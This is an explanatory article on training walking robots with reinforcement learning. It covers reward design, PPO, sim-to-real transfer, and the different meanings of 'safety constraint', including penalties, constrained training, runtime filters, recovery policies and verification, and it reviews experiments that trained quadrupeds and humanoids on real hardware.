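# Reinforcement Learning for Walking Robots: Hardware Failures and the Case for Safety Constraints

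## How robots learn to move by reinforcement learning, and what a safety constraint is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Since the late 2010s it has become one of the main ways to make legged robots walk, including four-legged robots (quadrupeds) and two-legged robots (bipeds, or humanoids if they also have a torso and arms). Older walking controllers use a simplified model of the robot's mechanics to compute each step as the robot moves. A learned controller is a neural network, usually trained almost entirely in a simulator before it is loaded onto a robot.

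Learned controllers cope well with rough ground, stairs and shoves, but their safety is hard to guarantee. Some of these robots weigh as much as an adult, their motors can injure people, and a biped that loses its balance can fall on people or objects nearby. Engineers don't write rules for what the network should do when a foot catches or a sensor fails. Its response depends on its training, which may never have included that case. One proposed remedy is the safety constraint, a limit that engineers state separately from the score the controller is trained to maximize, such as a maximum torque at the knee. People use the term loosely for several mechanisms that fail in different ways, and telling them apart requires knowing how a walking controller is trained.

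### State, action, reward and return

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. Time is divided into short steps, often a fiftieth of a second each. The state $s$ at each step describes the robot and its surroundings, including joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body, and the shape and slipperiness of the ground. The controller picks an action $a$, physics produces the next state, and a reward function gives a number $r$ for how well that step went. Training changes the policy $\pi(a|s)$, the function that turns states into actions.

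Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ sits a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If every step earns a reward of 1, the sum comes to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 33 for $\gamma = 0.97$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. At fifty steps a second those figures correspond to two thirds of a second and two seconds, so the score does not reach very far into the future. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found that the lower value helped when a humanoid only had to follow a speed command, and the higher one when it had to reproduce recorded human motions such as a dance.

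A real robot never measures the full state. It has encoders in its joints, an inertial sensor in its body, and sometimes cameras or a laser scanner, but none of these directly measures the friction of the floor. Engineers therefore give the policy observations from the sensors, often with a short history of earlier ones, which can help it infer what the sensors cannot measure directly.

The reward is where the engineer says what walking well means. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, describe the common form as a weighted sum of many terms. A representative version, put together from the quantities in their survey and the terms Seo and colleagues use, looks like this:

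$$r = c_1 e^{-\|v^*-v\|^2} + c_2 e^{-(\omega^*-\omega)^2} + c_3 - c_4 \sum_j \tau_j^2 - c_5 \|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2$$

The first two terms reward tracking and are largest when the robot's velocity $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ match the commanded values $v^*$ and $\omega^*$. The constant $c_3$ rewards each step in which the robot has not fallen. The $c_4$ term penalizes torque $\tau_j$ at each joint as a proxy for energy use, though some engineers penalize mechanical power (torque times joint speed) instead. The last term penalizes jerky changes in command.

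The engineer picks all the weights by hand, and Ha and colleagues call the balancing laborious. Leaving terms out can produce odd movements. In their example, a widely used simulated humanoid rewarded only for moving forward tends to glide along with its joints rattling back and forth at a high frequency that motors on a real robot could not produce. For reasons like this, humanoid rewards have often had more than twenty terms, although Seo and colleagues got working gaits with fewer than ten.

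### From a target angle to a torque

In most systems the policy does not command torque. Its action is a target angle for each joint, and a simple control law at the joint turns that angle into torque:

$$\text{torque} = k_p(\text{target angle} - \text{angle}) - k_d(\text{joint velocity})$$

The first part acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target, with stiffness $k_p$, and the second acts like a damper that resists motion. Engineers call this joint law a PD controller, for proportional and derivative. Ha and colleagues report that the policy typically updates its targets about 50 times a second, while the joint law computes a new torque about 1,000 times a second. Some policies output torque directly, but they have to run at roughly the faster rate.

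The name "target angle" is a bit misleading, because the joint generally doesn't reach that angle. The policy can set a distant target simply to produce a large torque. Suppose a knee has $k_p = 100$ newton-metres per radian and $k_d = 2$ newton-metre-seconds per radian (illustrative values). The foot lands, the impact bends the knee at 5 radians a second, and the policy has set a target 0.9 radians away in the straightening direction. The torque straightening the knee is then $100 \times 0.9 - 2 \times (-5) = 100$ newton-metres.

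Seo and colleagues limited each joint's target according to the joint's range of motion, which made training more stable. This limit also indirectly caps force, so they advised dropping it if a robot turns out not to produce enough torque.

### One training run

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives the usual reasons for training in simulation. A robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which on hardware would wear out parts, cause serious falls and require a person standing by to pick the robot up. The disturbances that matter most for safety are also rare, so a robot practising in a laboratory would hardly ever encounter them.

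Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues set the pattern for much later work with *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained ANYmal C, a four-legged robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics, to cross slopes, stairs, rubble and loose obstacles. Earlier policies for comparable ground had taken 12 to 120 hours to train. This one took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor, because about 4,000 copies of the robot practised at once in the same simulated landscape.

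For each simulated robot, the network receives the body velocity, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, the robot's previous action, 108 measurements of ground height from a grid around the body, and a commanded heading and speed. At first the network's output is close to random and the robots fall over. Whenever a robot's body touches the ground, the simulator counts a crash and resets the robot. The reward has nine terms, including penalties for torque, joint acceleration, and hitting a knee or shank against something. The most serious consequence of a fall is probably the reset, because it cuts off the reward the robot would otherwise have gone on to collect.

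After a short burst of practice the learning algorithm updates the policy, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). In outline:

1. The policy gives probabilities over actions, not one fixed action, so 4,000 robots try 4,000 slightly different things.
2. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each state. Comparing that prediction with what actually followed gives the advantage $\hat{A}$, a measure of how much better or worse the action turned out than expected.
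3. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. It tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new and old probability, and maximises $\min(\rho\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A})$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, there is nothing to gain from pushing the ratio past 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one.
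4. It throws the data away and the robots practise again with the new policy.

PPO uses clipping to keep each policy update small, because the data come from the old policy and give little information about the situations a very different policy would encounter. Ha and colleagues attribute PPO's popularity among roboticists to its reliable convergence, which matters more than data efficiency when simulated data are very easy to generate.

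Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffers if each robot takes fewer than 25 consecutive steps, or half a second of simulated time, between updates. With 4,000 robots, 25 steps each gives 100,000 samples per update. Over 1,500 updates, that adds up to 150 million steps, or about five weeks of continuous walking by a single robot. If the number of samples per update is fixed, adding robots means that each takes fewer steps between updates, and beyond some point the policy's performance falls sharply.

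An episode ends when the robot falls or reaches a 20-second time limit. A naive implementation would treat a robot that was walking well at 20 seconds as if it would earn no further reward. The critic cannot predict this cutoff because neither it nor the policy observes the elapsed time. The fix is to add the critic's estimate of future reward when the time limit, rather than a fall, ends the episode. Several popular software packages omitted this step at the time.

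The terrain gets harder as a robot improves, like levels in a video game. A robot that walks off the edge of its 8-metre tile moves up a level, and one that covers less than half the distance it should at its commanded speed moves down. Steps rise from 5 to 20 centimetres across the levels, and slopes steepen from flat to 25 degrees. After 500 updates the policy could handle slopes and go down stairs but could not yet climb stairs reliably. By 1,000 updates, every terrain had robots on its hardest level.

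Seo and colleagues, at Amazon, have since applied this approach to two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, training walking policies for them in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They replaced PPO with off-policy algorithms, which reuse old data, and reported that these coped with frequent strong pushes in training where PPO struggled. However, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) write in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* that off-policy methods have not yet proven effective for legged locomotion. The G1 and T1 results, which include runs on the physical robots, seem to be fairly direct evidence to the contrary, though PPO remains the default.

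### Leaving the simulator

A policy that walks in simulation may fall over immediately on the real robot. This difference between simulation and reality is called the sim-to-real gap. Ha and colleagues list some common causes: motors that respond differently as they heat up, communication delays that vary, and rubber feet where the simulator assumes rigid ones. Training can make the problem worse because optimisation tends to exploit the simulator's errors.

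A better simulator is part of the answer. ANYmal's joints contain springs that are hard to model, so Rudin and colleagues used a neural network instead of a textbook motor equation to compute the torque that a joint command produces. Ha and colleagues caution against taking "model-free", the usual label for algorithms like PPO, too literally, because the algorithm needs no model of physics itself but trains in a simulator, which is such a model.

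The other part is domain randomization. Each simulated robot gets its own value for friction or mass from a range, instead of one best guess, in the hope that the real value falls within that range. Rudin and colleagues drew the friction coefficient from between 0.5 and 1.25, added sensor noise based on measurements from the real robot, and pushed the body every ten seconds by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction. Seo and colleagues varied mass, friction, the joint gains and the delay before an action takes effect, plus the centre of mass for the G1. Frey and colleagues note a drawback: the policy becomes an average solution that isn't fitted to any particular robot or floor.

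The ranges also matter for safety, because they are about the closest thing the finished policy has to a specification. Wet ice has a friction coefficient far below 0.5. A policy from the 2021 run might manage on it, but its training gives no evidence that it would. A situation unlike those in training is called an out-of-distribution state. Randomization widens the range of situations covered in training, but some still fall outside it. Frey and colleagues name several such states that current simulators still handle badly, including feet tangled in vegetation and ground that gives way.

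A third technique helps the robot cope with conditions it cannot measure. *Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Gurram, Uttam and Ohol, 2024) describes how a team led by Joonho Lee did this in 2020. A teacher policy first trains with privileged information that only a simulator can supply: which feet are touching the ground, the contact forces, and the exact shape of the terrain. An encoder network compresses this information into a short list of numbers. Then a student policy, the only one used on the real robot, learns to reproduce both those numbers and the teacher's actions from two seconds of joint angles and inertial readings (100 observations), which the real robot can measure. When a foot slips, those readings change, and the student in effect infers from them that the floor is slippery.

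A later variant, rapid motor adaptation, compresses 17 numbers describing the robot and its surroundings, such as friction, motor strength and local ground height, into 8, which a separate module estimates as the robot walks. Both methods learn to make their estimates from simulated sensor histories. If a sensor fails in a way the simulation didn't include, the policy may act on a wrong estimate of the ground under the robot.

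In the dominant approach, engineers transfer the policy by copying the network to the robot's computer and running it with no further training. These networks are small, under 10 million parameters according to Frey and colleagues, so a modest onboard computer can run them fast enough. The policy usually stays fixed after that, but Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* that gears wear, sensors drift and people make repairs, so the robot's body slowly comes to differ from the simulated one even if the floor stays the same.

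### How mature the results are

Individual papers report individual successes, often a single trial, which makes it hard to judge a field from them. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, tried to do so with a scale of real-world success:

- Level 0: simulation only
- Level 1: limited laboratory conditions
- Level 2: diverse laboratory conditions
- Level 3: confined real-world conditions
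- Level 4: diverse, representative real-world conditions
- Level 5: use in a commercial product

The scale measures how far a method has progressed, regardless of the task's difficulty, and it rates individual papers rather than whole fields. According to the survey, the ratings can be subjective because they rely only on what each paper reports.

Tang and colleagues judged quadruped walking to be more mature than biped walking. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had all said that they use reinforcement learning to control their quadrupeds, which is level 5 by definition. Researchers had shown bipeds walking indoors, outdoors and on stairs, as well as running and jumping, but there was less of this work and the real-world abilities were more limited. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to expensive hardware and, more importantly, to mechanics, because bipeds are inherently less stable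 than quadrupeds and prone to catastrophic failure after a control error.

Manipulation (picking up, turning and assembling objects) was generally less mature than locomotion, with impressive demonstrations but few real-world deployments. Contact with objects is hard to simulate, and a robot in a kitchen has to handle an open-ended variety of them, whereas walking is more or less one task. Reinforcement learning had worked best where engineers could list the tasks in advance, as in grasping or assembly. Physical interaction with people was even less mature, partly because realistic practice with humans is so hard to collect.

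Two years later, the order of difficulty looks much the same, but the gap between four-legged and two-legged robots has narrowed. Frey and colleagues describe quadruped locomotion as an approachable problem that reinforcement learning solves reliably in diverse environments, especially when the robot has data on the shape of the ground. Hardware is quickly becoming less of an obstacle for bipeds. Entry-level humanoids were on sale from 4,900 dollars in 2025, and many companies are planning or starting mass production in 2026. After the 15-minute result, training time is hardly an obstacle either. The mechanics of walking on two legs have not changed, and Frey and colleagues judge that purely reactive walking is not enough for bipeds, because many of their tasks need exact foot placement and some ability to recognize what they are stepping on.

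Safety has advanced less than capability, and in 2024 Ha and colleagues listed it among the field's unsolved problems. They wrote that learned policies struggle in safety-critical settings such as stepping stones and confined spaces. Many algorithms for safe reinforcement learning existed, but their inventors had mostly studied theoretical properties and synthetic tasks, and researchers had only recently begun testing them on legged robots. Control engineers had long used components that check a policy's commands during operation, but these had seen very little use in locomotion.

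By July 2026 Frey and colleagues could cite more examples in their review, but they still say that verifying and certifying the safety of legged robots' control policies "remains an open problem", with a substantial gap between what the robots can do and what anyone can formally guarantee. They also suggest that robots that only walk will probably need minimal regulatory oversight, and that robots that handle objects and deal with people will need much more. That seems too relaxed given this gap, because a heavy robot that can only walk can still fall on someone.

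### Four ways to limit the torque at a knee

If the gearbox in the knee described earlier is safe up to 80 newton-metres, the landing, which called for 100, would exceed its limit. An engineer has four quite different options for preventing this, and any of them could be described in a press release as a safety constraint.

The simplest is a penalty in the reward. Suppose the engineer subtracts 0.01 for each newton-metre above 80, so the hard landing loses 0.2. If ordinary walking earns about 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.97, the discounted future reward is about 33, far more than the 0.2 lost by a push that prevents a fall. Training will then favour overloading the knee whenever that keeps the robot up. If the penalty is 2 per newton-metre, the same push loses 40, and training favours falling over. A weight between these two may give acceptable behaviour, but it doesn't enforce a limit of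 80, because the robot can still exceed 80 whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. The 2021 run used torque penalties of this kind.

Alternatively, the engineer can state the limit as a constraint in training. The problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process, in which the training algorithm maximises the return subject to a cap on some expected cost. For example, the knee torque may exceed 80 newton-metres in at most one step in a thousand. The algorithm has to find a trade-off that meets the cap, and the engineer can set the limit in units that a mechanic would understand.

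But this kind of training still produces only a network. At fifty control steps a second, an overload in one step per thousand means one every 20 seconds on average, and that average comes from simulated landings. On a floor outside the randomized range, the rate could be anything, and no component of the robot checks it. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues for going beyond the plain reward because unconstrained policies on real machines still cause joint collisions, excessive torques and foot slips. Its method, tested on a six-legged robot on snowy slopes and stairs, adds a model-based optimiser to the control loop and can impose hard and soft limits in training or deployment, so it combines this option with the next.

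A safety filter works while the robot is running. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes such filters as admitting or modifying the actions a policy proposes, which keeps the task separate from enforcing safety. When the knee bends at 5 radians a second, the damping part already contributes 10 newton-metres, so the spring part may add at most 70, and the filter moves the target from 0.9 to 0.7 radians from the joint's current angle. The filter does this however the policy was trained, so Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) use one in *Shield-Loco* to impose limits that were absent in training. They report far fewer violations on a real quadruped in cluttered surroundings.

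The joint law computes about twenty torques between one policy decision and the next, and the knee moves in the meantime, so a command that passes a check at the policy's rate can still break the torque limit a few milliseconds later. Capping the torque inside the joint law's faster loop avoids this. But if the leg needs 100 newton-metres and the cap allows only 80, the knee may buckle and the robot may fall with its gearbox intact. More elaborate filters are designed to predict such consequences. Some use a barrier function, a formula that stays non-negative as long as the state is safe.

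The filter's effectiveness also depends on the low-level controller that carries out its commands. In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026), a filter corrected the planned steps of a biped whose policy had been trained on the task reward alone. Some violations persisted because the low-level controller did not follow the corrected commands exactly. Adding a safety term to the reward while keeping the filter reduced measured violations to zero in one trial. Penalties and filters appear to complement each other, since a policy that rarely outputs unsafe commands leaves the filter less to correct.

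Verification changes nothing in the robot. It is a demonstration, before deployment, that a stated property holds for every case in a defined set. Some properties are easy. If the last line of the motor software replaces any request above 80 with 80, then no input whatever can produce a larger request, and the proof takes a sentence. (It is a proof about the software. On many of these robots torque is inferred from motor current, so a wrong motor constant would still overload the gearbox.)

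Even without that line, the torque the control law can request has a provable limit. If the target and actual angles both lie within a range of 2.5 radians, and the joint never turns faster than 20 radians a second, the requested torque cannot exceed $100 \times 2.5 + 2 \times 20 = 290$ newton-metres. This limit holds for any neural network, but it is too high to protect the gearbox.

An example of the property people want is that the robot, with its knees capped at 80, stays upright for every friction value from 0.5 to 1.25 and every shove up to 1 metre per second. The 2021 run simulated an enormous number of such cases, but these were only a sample, and a sample can miss the combination that fails. A proof has to cover the network, the body and the contact with the ground together. Frey and colleagues list the available mathematical tools and explain that they fall short partly because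 it is difficult even to define which states are safe when the robot has only a partial view of its situation and the dynamics are this complicated.

A proof would also be specific to one network on one body. Nguyen and colleagues look at humanoids that keep learning after deployment, where every update would have to stay within a safe region. They find that no system they reviewed explicitly ensures that an update preserves the robot's existing safety-critical abilities, and that existing safeguards mostly ignore changes in the robot's body.

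## Legged robots that learned to walk on the real machine

A few research groups have trained legged robots by trial and error on real hardware instead of in a simulator. This removes the sim-to-real gap, but any fall can damage the robot. These groups therefore had to address safety during training, which engineers can postpone when they train in simulation.

### Two hours on the Minitaur

Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the Minitaur, a four-legged robot of about 7 kilograms with two motors per leg. In most earlier hardware experiments, learning had only tuned a few parameters of a predesigned gait. In this one, a neural network started from random weights and set the motor targets directly. The team believed they were the first to use deep reinforcement learning on a real quadruped without pretraining in simulation.

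Learning took 160,000 control steps over about 400 attempts, each ending after ten seconds or when the robot fell. At 50 steps a second, that is 53 minutes of movement, but the session lasted two hours. Resetting the robot by hand probably accounts for much of the difference. The team used soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, because PPO would waste too much data at this scale.

Their version of soft actor-critic maximizes the return under a constraint that keeps the policy's actions at least a set amount random on average. This constraint made the robot keep experimenting and has nothing to do with safety. In simulation, it helped the robot break a habit of diving forward, a common cause of falls. The hardware had more modest protection: soft joint gains, smoothed commands for the first 50 attempts, and reward penalties for rolling sideways or folding the front legs under the body.

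The finished policy walked at 0.32 metres per second and passed all ten repetitions of tests on a slope, wooden blocks and steps, none of which were used in training. Haarnoja and colleagues don't report how many times the robot fell, but they warn that falls quickly damage the hardware. The two obstacles they identify in their conclusion are heavy dependence on manual resets and the lack of a safety layer that would allow learning on bigger robots such as ANYmal.

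### Keeping the robot in the room and on its feet

Two years later, *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) addressed both obstacles with the same kind of robot. A robot that only learns to walk forward soon reaches the edge of its training area, and a person has to carry it back, so this one learned separate policies for walking forward and backward. Before each attempt, a scheduler picked the direction that pointed toward the centre of the area. If the robot fell, a hand-written controller stood it up again, which took more than 12 seconds, longer than the attempt itself.

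To reduce falls, the team stated a limit on tilt as a constraint in training:

$$\text{maximize the expected return subject to } \mathbb{E}\left[\min(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\ 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|)\right] \ge 0$$

The algorithm adds the bracketed margin, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the reward. While the robot tilts too far, $\lambda$ rises and staying level counts for more. Once the tilt is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. This works as a reward penalty whose weight adjusts automatically, which is valuable on hardware because testing different weights by hand means more rounds of falls. But like the earlier cap on knee torque, the limit applies only to an average, so the robot can still fall occasionally.

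The robot learned to walk in both directions in an hour and a half on a flat floor of 5 by 2 metres. Two of three runs needed no human help, and in the third someone had to free the robot from a corner twice. Ha and colleagues estimated that the 2018 system needed hundreds of interventions per run. They also trained the robot on a memory-foam mattress and on rubber doormats with crevices. These surfaces are hard to simulate, and a policy trained on a flat floor could not walk on them. The robot needed 20 to 30 manual resets on these surfaces, mostly because the training area was smaller.

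The robot could get up by itself, so "zero manual resets" doesn't mean it never fell. The comparison of falls comes from simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times with the constraint and over 100 times without it. A fixed penalty with the best weight did slightly better than the constraint, but finding that weight on a real robot would have caused more of the falls the constraint was meant to prevent.

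### Handing control to a recovery policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a second controller that can take over before the robot falls, whereas a constraint in the training objective only discourages falls. A learner policy learns the task and makes mistakes along the way, while a safe recovery policy only returns the robot to a steady stance.

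The rule for switching between them relies on two sets of states. The failure set contains the falls, defined as a body height below 10 centimetres. Around it lies a larger trigger set of states that are close to a fall but still recoverable. For the robot in the hardware experiments, the Unitree A1 quadruped, a state belongs to the trigger set if the body is lower than 20 or higher than 30 centimetres, leans more than about 15 degrees, moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second, or rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second. At each decision, the system works as follows:

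1. If the robot is in the trigger set, the recovery policy acts.
2. If the robot is outside the trigger set and the learner was already in control, the learner carries on.
3. If the robot is outside it but the recovery policy was in control, the system predicts what would happen if the learner took over. It uses an approximate model that treats the robot as one rigid body pushed by forces at its feet, and looks $w$ steps ahead.
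4. If no predicted state falls in the trigger set, the learner gets control back. Otherwise the recovery policy keeps it and the system checks again at the next step.
5. Whenever the recovery policy acts, the learner's reward drops by 1, so it gradually learns to avoid needing rescue.

The prediction in steps 3 and 4 stops the two policies from passing control back and forth at the edge of the trigger set. In simulation, the robot fell 551 times on the catwalk task without this look-ahead, 335 times with ten steps of it (0.16 seconds) and 204 times with twenty. Looking ahead also led to more intervention and, at twenty steps, a somewhat lower reward.

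On the real robot, though, the team set $w$ to zero because the prediction took too much computation, and the recovery policy held control for one second each time. So there is no hardware evidence for the part of the rule that most distinguishes it from earlier methods. The recovery policy was a conventional controller tuned in simulation, which had worked better on hardware than a learned one.

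The four tasks went like this:

| Task | Training on the A1 | Falls on the A1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait: walk on less energy | 45 min | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk: keep left and right feet close together | 29 min | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 40.9% narrower than normal |
| Two-leg balance: stand on one diagonal pair of legs | 28 min | Fewer than 5 | Up to four hops, against two before training |
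| Pacing: move the legs on each side together | Simulation only | None possible | 9.5% of simulated attempts ended in a fall |

The three hardware runs add up to 102 minutes, while the paper's abstract gives 115. The policy for two-leg balance had trained in simulation first, and the other two started on the robot with no prior training. Even so, the robot could already walk when training began, because a conventional controller computed the motor torques while the learner chose step frequency, timing and, in some tasks, foot placement. Before training, the team had also tuned the trigger set on the real A1 under a random policy, and the fall counts exclude that tuning.

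In simulation, Yang and colleagues compared their method with four others: a standard algorithm called TRPO that does not account for safety, TRPO with a penalty for falling, a constrained algorithm called PCPO, and Recovery RL, which also has two policies but switches when a neural network predicts danger. On average, the robot fell 48.6% less often with their method. A full comparison on hardware was not feasible because the other methods could not collect ten attempts without a fall. Recovery RL avoided falls in the first round of the catwalk, but did so by using the recovery policy for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the new rule. Its network was trained to predict danger in simulation, using a policy meant to cause falls, and on the real robot it predicted danger nearly everywhere.

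Two-leg balance shows the limits of the approach, since the recovery policy still handled 67.5% of the steps at the end, down from 82.5% at first. The paper's formal guarantee bounds the loss of task performance under simplified linear dynamics, but it does not bound the number of falls.

Takeovers also distort what the robot learns. Suppose the learner proposes a reckless lunge, and the recovery policy overrides it and steadies the robot. The stored data then pair the lunge with a good outcome. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, count Yang's method among those that leave this mismatch uncorrected, and they propose a simple remedy for PPO. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of the probabilities of its steps, and those of the recovery policy don't depend on the learner's weights $\theta$, so they vanish when one differentiates. What remains is

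$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\,:\,\text{learner acts}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\; G\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return of the two policies together and $G$ is the return of one attempt. The recovery steps still count toward $G$, but the learner gets no direct credit or blame for actions it didn't take. On a simulated Unitree Go1 quadruped, the full method had 21 times fewer training falls than plain PPO. Much of that presumably comes from having a recovery controller at all. The method also assumes that the recovery controller stays switched on after training, so an engineer who removes it at deployment gets a different and less tested robot.

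### Twenty minutes on grass and bark

*A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) used no safety constraint or recovery policy. It relied on fast learning and on a robot light enough to survive its falls. The robot, an A1, learned to walk from scratch, choosing its own joint targets, in about 20 minutes and 20,000 control steps. It did so on foam tiles, a mattress, a thick layer of bark, a lawn and a sloping dirt trail.

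The speed came mostly from careful engineering. A laptop ran an existing type of algorithm in real time, updating its critic 20 times for every step the robot took. After 5 minutes on the foam tiles, the robot inched forward. After 10, it took steps too large for it to keep its balance, and after 15 it had settled on a more cautious gait. An attempt ended when the body tilted more than 30 degrees, and a learned reset policy from earlier work got the robot back on its feet. People only had to lift the robot and turn it around when it was about to leave the area.

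In one early failure, the team rewarded the robot for forward speed measured along its own body. A robot that pitches onto its head moves very fast in that direction, so it learned to dive. The team fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead. A tilt limit would probably have stopped the dives too, but the robot would still have been rewarded for diving.

The team imposed one hard limit, which kept each action's joint targets within 0.2 or 0.4 radians of a default pose, depending on the joint. Without this limit, a simulated robot made no progress. Bending the knees more in the default pose also led to fewer failures on the real robot. Both measures reduce the number of violent movements that a random policy can produce, but neither guarantees that the robot won't fall.

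### Easing off near the limit

All the robots so far weighed less than 13 kilograms. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a Unitree B1, a quadruped of 60 kilograms for which a fall is a serious matter. Their method, ROGER, changes the weights in the reward continuously as the robot nears a limit. For each penalty, here roll and pitch, the engineer picks a threshold $\tau$. The method estimates the current size $p$ of the penalty from recent attempts, allowing for random variation, and computes

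$$\Delta = \min\left(\sum_j (p_j/\tau_j)^2,\ 1\right)$$

Forward speed then gets the weight $1-\Delta$, and the penalties share the weight $\Delta$ in proportion to their terms in the sum. The thresholds were 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. If the estimated roll is 0.1 radians and the pitch is zero, $\Delta$ is 0.25 and speed has a weight of 0.75. If the roll reaches 0.2 radians, speed has zero weight and the policy learns only to level out. The self-adjusting $\lambda$ of 2020 may need many updates to become large enough, but these weights respond immediately and can change within a single stride.

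The real B1 completed five trials of almost an hour each without falling, and its tilt stayed within the limits. It reached 0.1 metres per second after ten minutes and 0.3 after forty. The robot dragged a wheeled 15-kilogram frame with slack ropes that would catch it if it fell but gave it no support as it walked. When it reached the edge of the space, an experimenter paused the program and turned the robot around.

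It is unclear how much of this is due to ROGER. In simulation, training on speed alone broke the tilt limits most of the time, while ROGER broke them once in 50,000 steps. However, a well-tuned fixed penalty broke them only three times in 25,000 steps, and a rival method called CRPO never did. ROGER's advantage over those two was a final speed at least 50% higher. The controller was also unusually gentle, because a rhythm generator drove eight joints, the sideways hip joints stayed fixed, and the random variation changed once per attempt instead of at every step. ROGER did not prevent falls on a simulated one-legged hopper, which topples much more easily. The paper's proof covers only behaviour near the thresholds and at convergence. It also assumes that small changes in the policy have small effects, which is least true of the robots that most need protection.

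### Fine-tuning a policy that can already walk

Recent hardware work mostly starts from a policy trained in simulation and adjusts it on the robot. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) did this to teach a Unitree Go2, a quadruped of about 15 kilograms, to jump. They froze the original network and trained only a small correction to each layer, the product of a column and a row of numbers, which cut the number of trainable values by 99%. A recovery policy took over when the body tilted too far. In an hour on the robot, the average reward rose from −19 to −7, whereas it plateaued near −15 when they adjusted the full network.

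The failure counts appear to come from transferring the policy between two simulators. For trotting, adjusting the full network led to an average of 14.25 failures, adding the recovery policy reduced this to 7.5, and adding the small correction reduced it to zero. For jumping, there were still 2 failures with the small correction, although the text describes a zero-failure rate. Changing the policy less seems to have protected the robot at least as much as the recovery policy did. The team also found that a safe region learned in simulation often did not match the real robot, so a person still had to define it.

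Humanoids are harder to train this way because even a small loss of performance at the start can make them fall. So Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, hung a 3.4-kilogram humanoid called ToddlerBot from a robot arm by elastic ropes. The arm followed the robot's horizontal movements, sensed when it was falling, and lifted it for the next attempt. Twenty minutes of training on a treadmill doubled the robot's walking speed. The team adjusted only a short list of numbers that the policy uses as a description of the robot's mechanics. When they adjusted the whole policy, performance improved at first and then collapsed.

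When the arm stayed high throughout training, the reward climbed quickly but collapsed once the arm came down, because the policy had come to depend on the support. Hu and colleagues avoided this by lowering the arm gradually, by 2 centimetres in total. In the final test, the ropes still carried about 1 newton, or about 3% of the robot's weight. Their arm can lift 5 kilograms, and they suggest using an industrial arm or a crane for a full-sized humanoid.

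| Experiment | Year | Robot and mass | Time on hardware | Falls on hardware | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | 2018 | Minitaur, 7 kg | 2 h | No count | Frequent manual resets |
| Ha and colleagues | 2020 | Minitaur, 7 kg | 1.5 h on flat floor, 4.5 to 5.5 h on soft or uneven surfaces | No count | 0 to 2 resets on flat floor, 20 to 30 elsewhere |
| Yang and colleagues | 2022 | A1, 12.7 kg | 102 min over three tasks | Fewer than 5 | No resets in two of the tasks |
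| Smith and colleagues | 2022 | A1, 12.7 kg | 20 min per surface | No count | Lifting and turning the robot |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong | 2025 | B1, 60 kg | Five trials of almost 1 h | 0 | Turning the robot at the edges |
| Hu and colleagues | 2025 | ToddlerBot, 3.4 kg | 20 min | No count | Little; the arm did the resets |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | 2026 | Go2, about 15 kg | 1 h | No separate count | No figure |

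### Where the falls went

Training on hardware never became the normal method because data collection is slow and robots fall. These experiments quantify both problems. Twenty minutes of training on a lawn produces a gait for that lawn, whereas an earlier A1 policy mentioned by Smith and colleagues, trained in simulation to walk on many kinds of terrain, used 1.2 billion samples. A real robot would have to walk continuously for about four and a half months to collect that many, but a simulator produced them in a day.

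Yang's simulated robot, a model of a 24-kilogram quadruped, fell 335 times while learning the catwalk, even with ten steps of look-ahead and a recovery policy. Few laboratories would let a real robot of that weight fall so often. Learning in simulation is just as clumsy, but the falls do no damage, so nobody has to reduce them.

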